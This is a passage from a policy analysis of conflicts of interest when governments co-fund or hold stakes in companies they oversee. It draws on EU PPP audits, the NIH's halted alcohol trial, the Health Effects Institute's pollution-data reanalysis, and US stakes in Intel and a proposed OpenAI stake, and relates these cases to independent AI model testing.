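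Accounting rules also made partnerships attractive. EU rules may allow a government to leave a project's debt out of its official figures if the private partner bears most of the risks. This was an important consideration in five of the projects, worth €7.9 billion. The rules give a government a reason to describe risk as transferred even if it expects to take it back in an emergency.

The European Commission accepted that the projects had suffered delays and overruns but did not think that PPPs were necessarily the cause. It blamed Greece's exceptionally deep recession and argued that private finance had been the only viable way to complete the country's motorways within ten years. Greece's earlier experience supports the Commission on speed, since the government had needed up to 20 years and 31 procurement procedures to build 82 km of the Olympia route by conventional means. The Commission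 rejected the recommendations to concentrate support for PPPs in strategic sectors and to make EU money depend on evidence that a PPP was good value.

### What the audits can establish

The European auditors had good access to contracts and accounts for most of the 12 projects they examined, so their evidence on those projects' costs, delays and risk-sharing is strong. But they did not choose the projects at random, and none was in Britain, which had signed more than 1,000 of the 1,749 PPPs in the EU since 1990. In their press release, *EU Public Private Partnerships suffer from widespread shortcomings and limited benefits* (2018), the auditors claimed that PPPs with EU funding "cannot be regarded as an economically viable option" for public infrastructure. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 12 with no matched group of conventional projects. The auditors note in the report itself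 that conventionally built projects suffered similar delays and overruns. Metronet is even less representative, because the National Audit Office investigated it after it failed.

The audits contain less evidence on safety. They examined the public bodies that paid for the work or managed the contracts, and did not test whether safety inspectors became lenient. The National Audit Office mentions a derailment on the Central line in July 2007, the month Metronet collapsed, but only as a reason for lower reliability scores. Before the contracts began, according to the trade magazine Building, a parliamentary committee thought it disgraceful that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, had only one month to decide whether the Underground scheme was safe. This shows that the regulator was under time pressure, but not that it approved anything dangerous.

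### A broadband network that held its bidder to a forecast

The European Court of Auditors singled out the contract for a broadband network in the Gironde, in south-western France, as good practice because the company faced penalties if it attracted fewer customers than it had predicted in its bid. The network cost 2% less than planned and was built on time, although administrative problems delayed its opening by 16 months. By the end of 2015, its revenue had reached 84% of the forecast. In Meurthe-et-Moselle, in the north-east, the authorities also chose a company partly on its financial forecasts but bore the commercial risk themselves. Revenue there was only 51% of the forecast.

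It made sense for the companies in both places to bear the demand risk because they could influence demand by selling the service well, whereas the Greek motorway companies could do little about a national recession. Two broadband projects are too few to prove that the penalties made the difference. A third French project, in the Hautes-Pyrénées, did slightly better than the one in the Gironde, opening on time with 90% of its expected revenue.

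### When enforcement costs the state money

A government that guarantees a contractor's debts can lose money by enforcing its own contract. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it could withhold £20 million for poor work, but that doing so would raise the contractor's chance of collapse by 10 percentage points. If a collapse would cost the government £300 million, enforcement adds £30 million in expected costs, so the government loses £10 million on average. If private investors would bear the whole loss instead, the government gains £20 million. This calculation omits deterrence, although a contractor that expects leniency may do worse work in future. But the benefits of deterrence arrive later and are hard to measure, while officials would have to fund a rescue immediately. A government that guaranteed a developer's debts for a jointly built AI computing centre would face the same calculation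 when deciding whether to restrict that developer's models.

Greece fits this description well, because holding the companies to their contracts would have left it with unfinished roads and lawsuits. The evidence from London is mixed. London Underground avoided an independent report partly to protect public money, but it was not generally lenient with Metronet. It issued formal notices over poor track work and interpreted the station specifications strictly, which raised costs that the public sector could end up bearing. The Arbiter allowed Metronet less than a quarter of what it asked for, even though the company's survival was at stake. Unlike London Underground, he had no budget of his own that a rescue would reduce.

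Automatic penalties also reduce the temptation to be lenient. Most of the completed projects in the European audit were well maintained, which the auditors attributed to incentives and penalties in the contracts. In several projects, payments could fall automatically if standards slipped, so officials did not have to decide each time whether the company could afford the deduction. A government can still renegotiate the whole contract, as Greece did, but it has to do so openly and explain the cost.

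## Research funded jointly by government and industry

When a government and an industry share the cost of a study, the industry often earns more from one answer than from another. Faults in the study may also be harder to notice than faults in the roads and railways that public–private partnerships produce, which show sooner or later.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, stopped a jointly funded trial of moderate drinking four months after it began enrolling people, because NIH staff had courted the alcohol companies that were paying for most of it. By contrast, the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers, has operated since 1980.

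### A trial of one drink a day

Moderate drinkers tend to have less heart disease than people who do not drink, but some non-drinkers may have given up alcohol because they were already ill. An experiment could test whether alcohol itself protects the heart. The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial (MACH15) would have assigned about 7,800 people aged 50 or over with above-average cardiovascular risk to one drink a day or none, for an average of six years. It would have run at about 20 sites around the world, according to its protocol (Mukamal, 2017).

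The trial was to cost $88 million over ten years, according to NIH's staff newsletter (McManus, 2018, *Range of Issues Considered at 116th ACD Meeting*). The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism (NIAAA), the part of NIH that ran the trial, committed $20 million, and the drinks industry was to give about $68 million. Press accounts gave a total of $100 million, with $67 million from industry. On either count, industry was to pay at least two-thirds. Healio (2018) listed the companies as Anheuser-Busch InBev, Carlsberg, Diageo, Heineken and Pernod Ricard. Anheuser-Busch InBev withdrew a week before NIH ended the trial.

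NIH forbids its staff to solicit gifts, so the companies paid the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a separate non-profit that raises private money for the agency's research. The foundation named the donors on its website, but the trial's entry in the public registry of clinical trials mentioned only NIAAA.

### How the trial got its money

NIAAA staff, researchers and alcohol companies had been discussing the trial for many months before the foundation became involved. *Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) analyses these groups' emails from June 2013 to February 2015. Two university researchers made first contact with the industry by approaching Diageo. Trade associations and other producers joined later, and the International Center for Alcohol Policies, an industry body, collected their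 questions.

Those questions covered almost every part of the design. The companies discussed whether breast cancer would be a secondary outcome, whether to exclude women with a family history of it, which countries would host trial sites, and how the researchers would communicate any bad results. One executive suggested a narrower age range. The correspondence includes the hope that the study would show the "J curve", the graph on which light drinkers are healthier than abstainers, "in all its glory". Before the trial had any participants, one of the researchers assured the companies that an important finding would be "showing that moderate drinking is safe".

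The companies wanted NIAAA at the centre of the study so that other scientists would be more likely to trust the findings. NIAAA officials thought the trial was very unlikely to happen without industry money. Senior officials also hid the discussions from some of their colleagues. When a wine-industry blog reported in February 2014 that the foundation was looking for industry funding, a senior staff member who should have known about such a trial asked what was going on. According to the review panel's report, quoted in MDedge's *NIH cans study that relied on millions in funding from alcohol companies*, NIAAA's leaders agreed not to answer yet but noted that "we can't keep him totally in the dark".

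NIAAA then held a competition for the grant. Two or three scientists who went on to lead the trial had advised staff on the wording of the funding announcement. The panel concluded that NIAAA had effectively steered the money to an investigator it had already chosen.

The emails come from an appendix to the panel's report, so they may not represent everything the parties discussed. The researchers have defended the scientific integrity of their decisions. The episode also does not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture neatly, because scientists and officials sought the companies' money. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that officials, researchers and executives produced the biased design together.

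### What the design could have missed

The trial's main outcome was the first occurrence of any of five events: a non-fatal heart attack, a non-fatal stroke caused by a blocked artery, a hospital stay for angina, a procedure to reopen an artery of the heart or neck, or death from any cause. Reviewers whom NIH consulted objected that the list left out heart failure and found that the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to assess cancer. The panel concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms".

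A rough calculation suggests that the trial would probably have missed a 10% increase in breast cancer risk from a daily drink. Each group would have had 3,900 people. If half of them were women, and four in every 1,000 women developed breast cancer each year, the abstainers would have had about 47 cases in six years. The drinkers would have had about five more, but chance alone would produce a difference of ten or more nearly a third of the time.

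The main outcome included all deaths, so fatal harms would still have counted. A heart trial cannot be large enough to measure every other disease, and this kind of weakness can arise without industry money. *The Mediterranean diet and cardiovascular disease* describes a Spanish trial, with funding from the European Research Council, that compares giving up alcohol with moderate drinking. Its researchers had recruited more than 7,500 people by November 2025 and plan to follow them for four years, but they may have just as much trouble detecting effects on cancer. The alcohol companies' involvement was more troubling because they had privately discussed the cancer outcomes with people who needed their money. The protocol's summary lists no cancer outcome, though this does not prove that the companies kept it out.

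Direct evidence on whether industry money changes results in alcohol research is mixed. *Has industry funding biased studies of the protective effects of alcohol* (McCambridge and Hartwell, 2014) compared earlier observational studies with and without possible industry funding. It found no sign that funding affected results for heart disease or overall mortality. But for stroke, studies with possible industry funding found that drinkers had a 12% lower risk, while the others found a 7% higher risk that could have been due to chance.

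Stopping the trial also left its question unanswered, after NIH had spent about $16 million and enrolled only 105 people. The National Academies later reviewed the evidence on moderate drinking, reached no conclusion with high certainty, and considered such certainty unlikely without a randomised trial. The Spanish trial suggests that NIAAA's officials were too quick to assume that only the industry would pay for one.

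### NIH's new rules

*NIH halts trial funding following ‘significant process irregularities’* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2018) reports that the review found the foundation had "conducted its role appropriately". An intermediary can therefore do its job properly without preventing such irregularities. The NIH foundation handled the money for a study whose backers and leaders had already made contact, whereas the Gujarat experiment combined a central fund with random assignment of auditors and repeat measurements.

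NIH (2018) concentrated on those earlier stages in its formal response. Staff who propose a partnership must now describe their previous contact with possible donors. Outside scientists may not help write a funding announcement, and NIH must discuss the idea for each announcement in an open session. Workshops that shape an announcement should be open to the public online or have a public record. NIH also planned to keep a central list of partnerships that its institutes had refused for non-scientific reasons, so that a company could not simply take a refused proposal to another institute.

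Another principle requires NIH to make the final decisions on trial design and analysis. That would have done little here, since NIAAA's own senior staff were promoting the study. The disclosure form is also weak because it relies on the people who made the contacts to report them. Contact between NIAAA and the industry also went well beyond this trial. Researchers at the Universities of York and Stirling (2023) obtained emails between 43 NIAAA staff members and 15 industry groups from 2013 to 2020. Such contact is not misconduct in itself, but a form for new partnerships would record only part of it.

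### How the Health Effects Institute works

The Health Effects Institute grew out of discussions in 1978 and 1979 between the EPA's administrator and the heads of motor companies, who wanted research on vehicle emissions that both sides could trust. It typically gets half of its money from the EPA and half from companies that make or sell vehicles and engines (28 of them in 2000). Other organizations sometimes fund special projects.

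The Health Effects Institute's sponsors help choose its board but do not control individual studies. The EPA administrator and the main industry sponsors must agree on the board of directors, which then appoints two scientific committees without consulting them. The Research Committee selects studies through open competition. A separate Review Committee examines each completed study, so the scientists who chose a project do not also judge whether it succeeded. The institute says it publishes every result, favourable or not, with the Review Committee's commentary.

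The Health Effects Institute's conflict-of-interest policy allows sponsors' employees to sit on some advisory groups, such as one on new technologies and fuels, because those groups do not select, oversee or review studies.

### Checking two air-pollution studies

The institute's best-known test came in 1997, when the EPA issued new limits on fine particles in the air. The agency had relied partly on two long-term studies comparing death rates between cities. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found death rates 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The American Cancer Society study followed 552,138 adults in 154 cities and found death rates 17% higher where fine-particle pollution was highest than where it was lowest.

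Companies and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard refused to publish them because it had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* reports that an industry-backed group sent protesters in white lab coats to confront one of the study's authors in Washington with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" Under pressure from the EPA as well, Harvard and the American Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

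According to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the institute's board first appointed a nine-member expert panel. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies but did not automatically exclude people with public views on the EPA's limits. At least two members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of the evidence. A separate advisory board included another published critic, an employee of the oil company Mobil, an EPA scientist and a representative of the car workers' union.

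Thirteen research teams applied to do the work. The panel checked whether the qualified applicants had done advocacy research on the limits, had close ties to the original authors or had written the EPA's main scientific document on particles. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and the team presented its plan for public comment in April 1998. A written agreement gave the team full access to the confidential data at a secure computing facility and required it to return or destroy its copies afterwards. The original authors supplied data and explanations and could publish their comments alongside the results, but they took no part in the analysis.

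In the first stage, the team audited a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors, none of which changed the results much. The recalculated increase in mortality was 28% in the Six Cities Study, compared with 26% originally, and 18% in the American Cancer Society study, compared with 17%.

The second stage tested whether the link between particles and deaths survived different assumptions. Adding factors such as physical activity and marital status made little difference, but other tests weakened the link:

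- Particle levels had fallen while the Six Cities Study was under way. When the team took this into account, the link weakened substantially but remained statistically significant.
- Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they are not fully independent pieces of evidence. Correcting for this also reduced the estimates.
- Sulphur dioxide, another product of burning fuel, had its own link with mortality. Including it reduced the apparent effect of fine particles.

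The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution caused the deaths.

### Why opposing sides accepted the reanalysis

The EPA, industry and Congress all supported the reanalysis before anyone knew its results. Companies would get the independent look at the data they had demanded. Harvard could answer the charge of secrecy without breaking its promise to participants, and the EPA could defend its limits more easily if outsiders confirmed the evidence. Critics would have found it harder to dismiss the answers after helping to choose the team and the questions.

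The results confirmed the original calculations, which supported the EPA, while the findings on sulphur dioxide and neighbouring cities gave industry scientists legitimate reasons to ask for more research. But acceptance was not complete or permanent, and in August 2013 a committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the same two studies.

### Weak points of the institute

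Congress had doubts about the Health Effects Institute early on. At its request, GAO, the US government's audit office, examined in *Air Quality Standards* (1986) whether the institute was credible, reduced disputes and was worth its cost. Some objections still apply. Sponsors cannot choose individual studies or directly influence their findings, but the institute consults them on its five-year research plan, so they can influence which questions it studies.

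Independence does not guarantee correct results. In 2002 scientists at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found a problem in a statistical model used by most studies of daily pollution and deaths, including a large one funded by the Health Effects Institute. The institute's peer review had not prevented the error, but under its publication rule it published revised analyses with new commentaries.

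The reanalysis of the Harvard and American Cancer Society data took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication. The EPA had set its limits by then, so the results could inform only the next review. A similar delay in AI would mean testing a model long after it had been replaced.

The Health Effects Institute's funding is also fragile because it depends on both government and industry continuing to pay. In August 2025 its *Energy Research Program* (2025) fact sheet still described it as jointly funded. If the EPA withdrew its half, the committees and the publication rule could survive, but vehicle makers would be the main sponsors of research on their own emissions.

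### What could explain the difference

| | Alcohol trial | Air-pollution reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Who sought the money | Researchers and NIAAA staff, from companies, for this trial | The institute already had regular funding from both sides |
| Who set the question | NIAAA staff and researchers, after private talks with companies | An expert panel and an outside team, after public comment |
| Who chose the researchers | NIAAA staff, in effect before the competition | The expert panel, from 13 teams |
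| Who could stop publication | Never tested, since NIH ended the trial before it had results | No sponsor, under the institute's rule |
| What the funders wanted | Companies and NIAAA staff both expected to find a benefit | The EPA had limits to defend, and industry had reason to oppose them |

The funders' opposed interests may matter most. Suppose a finding in industry's favour makes the EPA 10% less likely to renew its half of the funding, while a finding against industry makes the companies 10% less likely to renew theirs. The institute then gains nothing by favouring either side. The alcohol trial had no such balance, because a finding that moderate drinking was harmful would have disappointed both the companies and the NIAAA officials who had recruited them. But the balance works only when the funders disagree. If the EPA and vehicle makers had both backed the same new fuel, equal funding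 would have offered little protection against a study biased in its favour.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences caused the outcomes, because the differences occurred together and the cases also differ in other ways. Krewski's team worked with data that others had already collected, so nobody could adjust the main outcome in advance to please a sponsor. The Health Effects Institute had been operating for 17 years when Harvard approached it, whereas the alcohol trial started with no sponsors and had to find them. The comparison also pairs a known scandal with a known success, and there may be balanced institutes that failed and privately arranged trials that produced sound results.

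### Rules for jointly funded evaluation

Companies should commit their money to a general fund before anyone decides which study it will pay for, so that researchers have no reason to promise a particular company a welcome result. This rule is easy to adopt and follows from how the alcohol trial went wrong. The same principle would apply to Britain's Alignment Project, which pools public and company money for AI safety research, and to a proposed clearinghouse between AI developers and their auditors.

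The people who write the research question should do so in public and record their contacts with funders. Companies can still contribute what they know. An AI developer may notice that a test mismeasures its model, just as an alcohol company might spot a practical flaw in a trial. If the company has to raise the problem in writing with a panel that includes its critics, others can judge whether its proposed change would improve the test or only make it easier to pass.

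Funders should also agree before the work starts that the evaluators will publish the result whatever it is. Evaluators of AI models may need to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. The agreement could let a separate review committee decide what to remove, since a developer could cite the same risk to suppress an embarrassing finding. The Harvard reanalysis shows that outsiders can examine confidential material thoroughly and publish their methods and conclusions without releasing the material.

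Finding funders with opposed interests is harder. A government that wants its AI companies to grow, or owns part of one, may, like the developer, want a model to pass its evaluation. Insurers and large customers would balance the developer's influence better, because they could lose money if a dangerous model passed. Their contributions would have to be large enough that losing them would matter to the evaluator.

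## US government stakes in chip and AI companies

Jointly funded research is safest when the funders want different results, but a government that owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason to want the same results as the company. At the start of December 2026, the US government owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and had stakes in dozens of other businesses. It also claimed a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China. It owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, although OpenAI had reportedly offered it a 5% stake. President Trump had also talked about a stake in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips.

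### What the government got from Intel

In August 2025 Intel agreed to issue the Commerce Department up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, in return for about $8.87 billion that the government had already awarded it but not yet paid. According to Intel's investor filing, *Form 8-K* (2025), about $5.7 billion of this was the rest of a grant under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The other $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a CHIPS programme that pays for defence chips. The average price was $20.47 a share, below the market price at the time.

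The Commerce Department gave up some of its contractual control over Intel in exchange for a financial interest in Intel's share price. The original grant agreement placed obligations on Intel, and the new contract discharges them as far as the law allows, except those for Secure Enclave. Trump wrote that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, which is fair in the sense that Intel had already been awarded the money.

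The US government's Intel shares carry votes, but the Commerce Department must normally follow the recommendations of Intel's board. It may vote as it likes on proposals that would break the agreement, make it harder for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. The department has no seat on the board. Before the deal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government would hold non-voting shares, according to Value the Markets' *Trump says Intel agreed to give US a stake in its company*.

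The department also received warrants, which are options to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling the factories that the government wants to keep under American ownership.

The government's stake was worth $36 billion by April 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Mint reported that it later peaked at $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion in a sell-off. If the $41 billion covers all 433.3 million shares, each was worth about $95.

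One clause in the Intel deal could set the government's interests as an investor against its interests as a buyer of defence chips. The department receives the 158.7 million shares linked to Secure Enclave from escrow as the government pays Intel. If some of the money is still unpaid when the programme ends, for whatever reason, the department gets half of the remaining shares free and Intel cancels the rest. The government could therefore get all the escrowed shares by paying $3.17 billion, or 79.4 million of them by paying nothing. As an investor, it does better by not paying if the share price is below $40. At the current price of $95 it does better by paying, so the clause does little harm now, but it would have rewarded non-payment at the price on the day of the deal.

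### How the government obtained the stake

The US government used its power over Intel to become a part owner of the company. Researchers who study state ownership usually ask about the reverse, whether a government goes easy on a company because it already owns part of it.

In early August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The two met on 11 August. A week later, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, proposed exchanging grants for shares. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shapiro told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes show that directors found the economic terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

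Intel's documents also show that its chief financial officer was told the board should consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration" and what it could do to help Intel, "including with customers", according to *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026).

These documents became public through a lawsuit that Intel shareholder Richard Paisner filed in April 2026 against the board and the Commerce Department. He alleges that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The court was due to hear the case on 10 December.

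Intel's staff recorded Shapiro's words at the time, before anyone had sued, so the notes are strong evidence of pressure. But they are only Intel's account, and the full meeting notes remain sealed at Intel's request. The notes also don't show that the administration later steered customers to Intel. The episode left the department with an institutional conflict of interest, but it doesn't fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the government wanted the arrangement more than the company did.

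### Dozens of smaller deals

A Wall Street Journal tally published in Mint lists 43 US government deals for shares or warrants since Trump returned to office, costing around $30 billion in total. At least 16 involve metals and other raw materials, 14 involve semiconductors and nine involve quantum computing. The Cato Institute counts 41 companies. Many of the quantum deals have not closed, so any total depends partly on whether the analyst includes them.

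No single office manages these investments. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* put the total at 30. The Commerce Department was responsible for 17, and the Defense and Energy departments and a federal development bank had the others. Congress authorised the government's bank investments in the 2008 financial crisis but has not approved the current programme, as Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS News. Democrats, who will control Congress from January 2027, have complained that nothing prevents the stakes from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions.

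### A share of chip sales to China

Nvidia and its rival AMD need Commerce Department licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. In August 2025 Trump announced that the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from Chinese sales of its H20 chip (Ruwitch, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*). AMD accepted the same percentage for a comparable chip. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% surcharge and offered other American chipmakers similar terms (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). Mint puts the Treasury's share under the January 2026 licensing rule at 15 to 20%, which conflicts with the 25% Trump announced.

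The original arrangement had a doubtful legal basis, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law prohibits fees for export licence applications. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips, including the H200. Chips made in Taiwan incur the tariff when they pass through the United States on their way to China, so the government can call the charge a tax on imports. The chipmakers had little reason to challenge either version, since the alternative to paying was to lose the sales. However, Paisner has sued Nvidia's directors over the payments. Nvidia's lawyers say the company only confirmed it would follow federal regulations and made no illegal agreement, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which relies on reporting by WIRED.

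The government receives the payment only if the sale goes ahead. At 25%, an official who refuses a licence for $4 billion of chips costs the Treasury $1 billion. Semafor reported in May 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, so little money may have been at stake so far.

### OpenAI's offer

On 2 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. OpenAI also suggested that other leading American AI companies contribute 5% each, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, say reports*. The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, an oil-funded state fund that pays residents an annual dividend. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the idea with Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary.

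The government had not accepted the offer by early December. When TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake.

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If a government test found a serious flaw and OpenAI's value fell by 10% as a result, the stake would lose $4.26 billion, more than 400 times the annual budget of CAISSI, the government's AI testing centre. In November, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, the stake would be worth $62.5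 billion and the same 10% fall would reduce its value by $6.25 billion. The government's conflict of interest therefore grows with the company's value, even if it buys no more shares.

Officials would see such a loss immediately, even though it would exist only on paper until the government sold its stake. A finding that prevented a disaster could protect the company's value in the long run, but nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen.

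### The idea of a stake in Nvidia

Trump raised the possibility of a US government stake in Nvidia in a CNBC interview on 23 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), he said he "would have loved it" but did not want to be sued, and joked about the Justice Department accusing the government of insider trading. He had not proposed it to the company but thought it was "probably not too late". On 1 December, Semafor reported that senior White House officials wanted people to take his comments seriously.

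The government has no obvious way to get shares in Nvidia. It obtained its Intel shares by releasing grants, but it has not given Nvidia equivalent funding. Primack argues that the administration has other leverage, because it had just helped Jensen Huang regain his job as Nvidia's chief executive. No formal proposal had followed by 2 December.

If the Commerce Department held Nvidia shares, the insider trading Trump joked about would be a real difficulty. The department knows whether it will approve a large export licence before investors do, so it could not easily buy or sell the shares without using that knowledge. Each licence would also benefit the government twice, through its percentage of the sale and through a higher share price.

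### Officials with AI shares of their own

A government stake in Nvidia would add to the personal stakes that many officials already hold. ProPublica found that 380 of Trump's political appointees or their spouses hold Nvidia stock or have other financial connections to the company. More than 320 have ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Trump himself owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, according to CBS News, and his latest disclosure lists purchases of up to $265,000 in September 2026. The White House says that independent institutions manage his investments and that neither he nor his family directs them.

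Officials' personal shareholdings are a separate problem from the government's own stakes, since the government would still own part of Intel even if every official sold their shares. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute covers appointees but not the president.

### The Commerce Department's overlapping jobs

The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, licenses chip exports and houses CAISI. In June 2026 it also made its first prominent use of export powers on AI models. It imposed controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards and later lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic suspended access to the models after the government ordered it to keep them away from foreign nationals. Days later OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.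 The government removed the controls on 30 June, two days before the report of OpenAI's offer appeared.

OpenAI, which had discussed a stake, received a request, while Anthropic, which had not, received an order. This difference could suggest a bargain, but the models may simply have posed different risks. OpenAI also had to hold back its model, and Anthropic regained access for its customers without giving up any shares. The offer may also be much older than the dispute. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes more than a year of talks about a donated stake of 1 to 5%.

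Lutnick discussed the OpenAI stake with Altman and heads the department that restricted OpenAI's competitor, so suspicion is reasonable even if he kept the two matters apart. The order of events cannot show whether the talks affected how officials treated either company. Internal records might, as they did for Intel, where notes directly connect the administration's goodwill with the board's decision. The department could reduce suspicion by publishing the test results and its reasons for each restriction.

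### General Motors under government ownership

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors (GM) for a stake of about 60%. The government held shares from 2009 until December 2013 and lost roughly $10 billion. Throughout that time, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had the power to investigate GM and its competitors and to order recalls.

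In 2010 NHTSA fined Toyota almost $49 million for responding too slowly to defects. The same year it looked at airbag failures in some GM cars and decided not to open a formal investigation. The cars had faulty ignition switches that could slip out of position, stalling the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares. A compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths.

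NHTSA had already declined to investigate the same problem in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, so what looks like favouritism may have another explanation. GM had also failed to tell the agency what its engineers knew. The Transportation Department's inspector general later blamed weak data analysis and poor training at NHTSA, which would have affected its work on every carmaker. One missed defect and a few fines are too little evidence to establish a pattern of leniency or strictness towards GM. A proper test would compare how often NHTSA acted on similar complaints about GM and its rivals before, during and after the period of government ownership.

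The government also kept its roles as shareholder and regulator further apart than it does now. The Treasury owned the GM shares and the Transportation Department regulated the cars, so no cabinet secretary was responsible for both. Lutnick is responsible for both the Intel shares and the chip licences.

### The case for stakes and the case against

Supporters want the public to share in the profits from AI. The Intel stake has gained about $32 billion on paper, which would have gone to other shareholders if the government had paid the grants without conditions. The public can also lose money, as it did on the GM stake. Even large gains can be modest per person. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six leading AI companies would be worth about $800 billion. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would distribute $32 billion, or a little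 under $100 for each US resident.

A tax could raise the same money without tying the government to particular companies. Anthropic has proposed payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector.

Supporters also argue that the United States needs reliable supplies of chips and minerals. This argument is more convincing for Intel, which needed capital and owns factories that would be hard to replace, than for OpenAI. Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that OpenAI has plenty of access to private money. Her colleague Sebastian Mallaby is less sure, because the company is losing money. In November OpenAI reduced its fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. If Mallaby is right, a government stake could become the first step towards a rescue, and the government would face the same pressures that London faced with Metronet.

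Opponents fear that the government will favour companies it partly owns. It has about 10% of Intel and 2% of GlobalFoundries, another American company that makes chips for others, so it has a claim to a larger share of the profit if a customer switches to Intel. A start-up that competes with both has no government shareholder. The Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), an opinion column, argues that stakes in some companies put more promising rivals at a disadvantage. These are predictions about incentives. The Intel documents do not show officials acting on those incentives, but they do provide direct evidence for another fear, that officials will press companies to hand over shares.

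Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research company Forrester, said that a government stake in OpenAI, taken before the company sells shares to the public, could ease investors' worries about US regulation. If so, OpenAI would benefit partly because investors expected regulators to treat it more gently or predictably. He also expected other countries to demand similar stakes in return for access to their markets. Those governments would then have a conflict of interest when testing American models.

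### Would non-voting shares or a separate fund help?

Limits on voting protect a company from interference by its government shareholder. They do little to reduce the government's incentive to protect the company, because a holder of 5% loses the same $4.26 billion whether or not its shares carry votes. The government can also influence a company it regulates without voting. Intel warned investors that the government's "substantial additional powers" over laws and regulations could limit the company's future deals.

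A golden share, like the one the US government holds in US Steel, lets the government veto certain corporate decisions and need not include any claim on profits. A government could use one to stop an AI company from moving its most important work abroad, but the veto alone would not give the public a share of the returns.

A separate fund would help more. Its managers could run it without any say in regulation, and CAISI's staff would not have to report to the department that owned the shares. Alaska's fund has its own trustees and professional staff, but the governor appoints both the trustees and the officials who regulate oil companies. A president would probably have similar power over both a federal fund and the agencies that oversee AI companies. Legal independence would therefore matter too, as it did for Europe's telephone regulators, and the law could protect CAISI's testers from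 dismissal.

The comparison with Alaska also leaves out a difference in what the funds own. Alaska put oil revenue into a portfolio of shares, bonds and property around the world, so its fund's value does not depend mainly on the companies that drill in the state. OpenAI's proposed fund would start with shares in the companies that the government tests. To copy Alaska, it would have to sell most of those shares and invest the money elsewhere.

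Selling the stake would take time. Hill and Menke describe a plan to sell a tenth of the shares each year, which would leave the government with half of its original stake after five years. The government would also need to set the sale dates in advance, so that nobody could accuse it of selling just before a bad test result. It would give up some of the future gains that made the stake attractive, although the public would still benefit from whatever the fund bought instead.

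Dividends could make the conflict worse in the meantime. Most voters don't know what the Treasury's shares are worth, but they would notice a smaller annual payment after regulators delayed a popular model. Alaska's government also relies on its fund to help pay for public services. If a federal fund reinvested its income until it had sold most of its AI shares, testers would face less pressure, but the public would wait longer for the benefit that OpenAI has offered as the reason for creating the fund.

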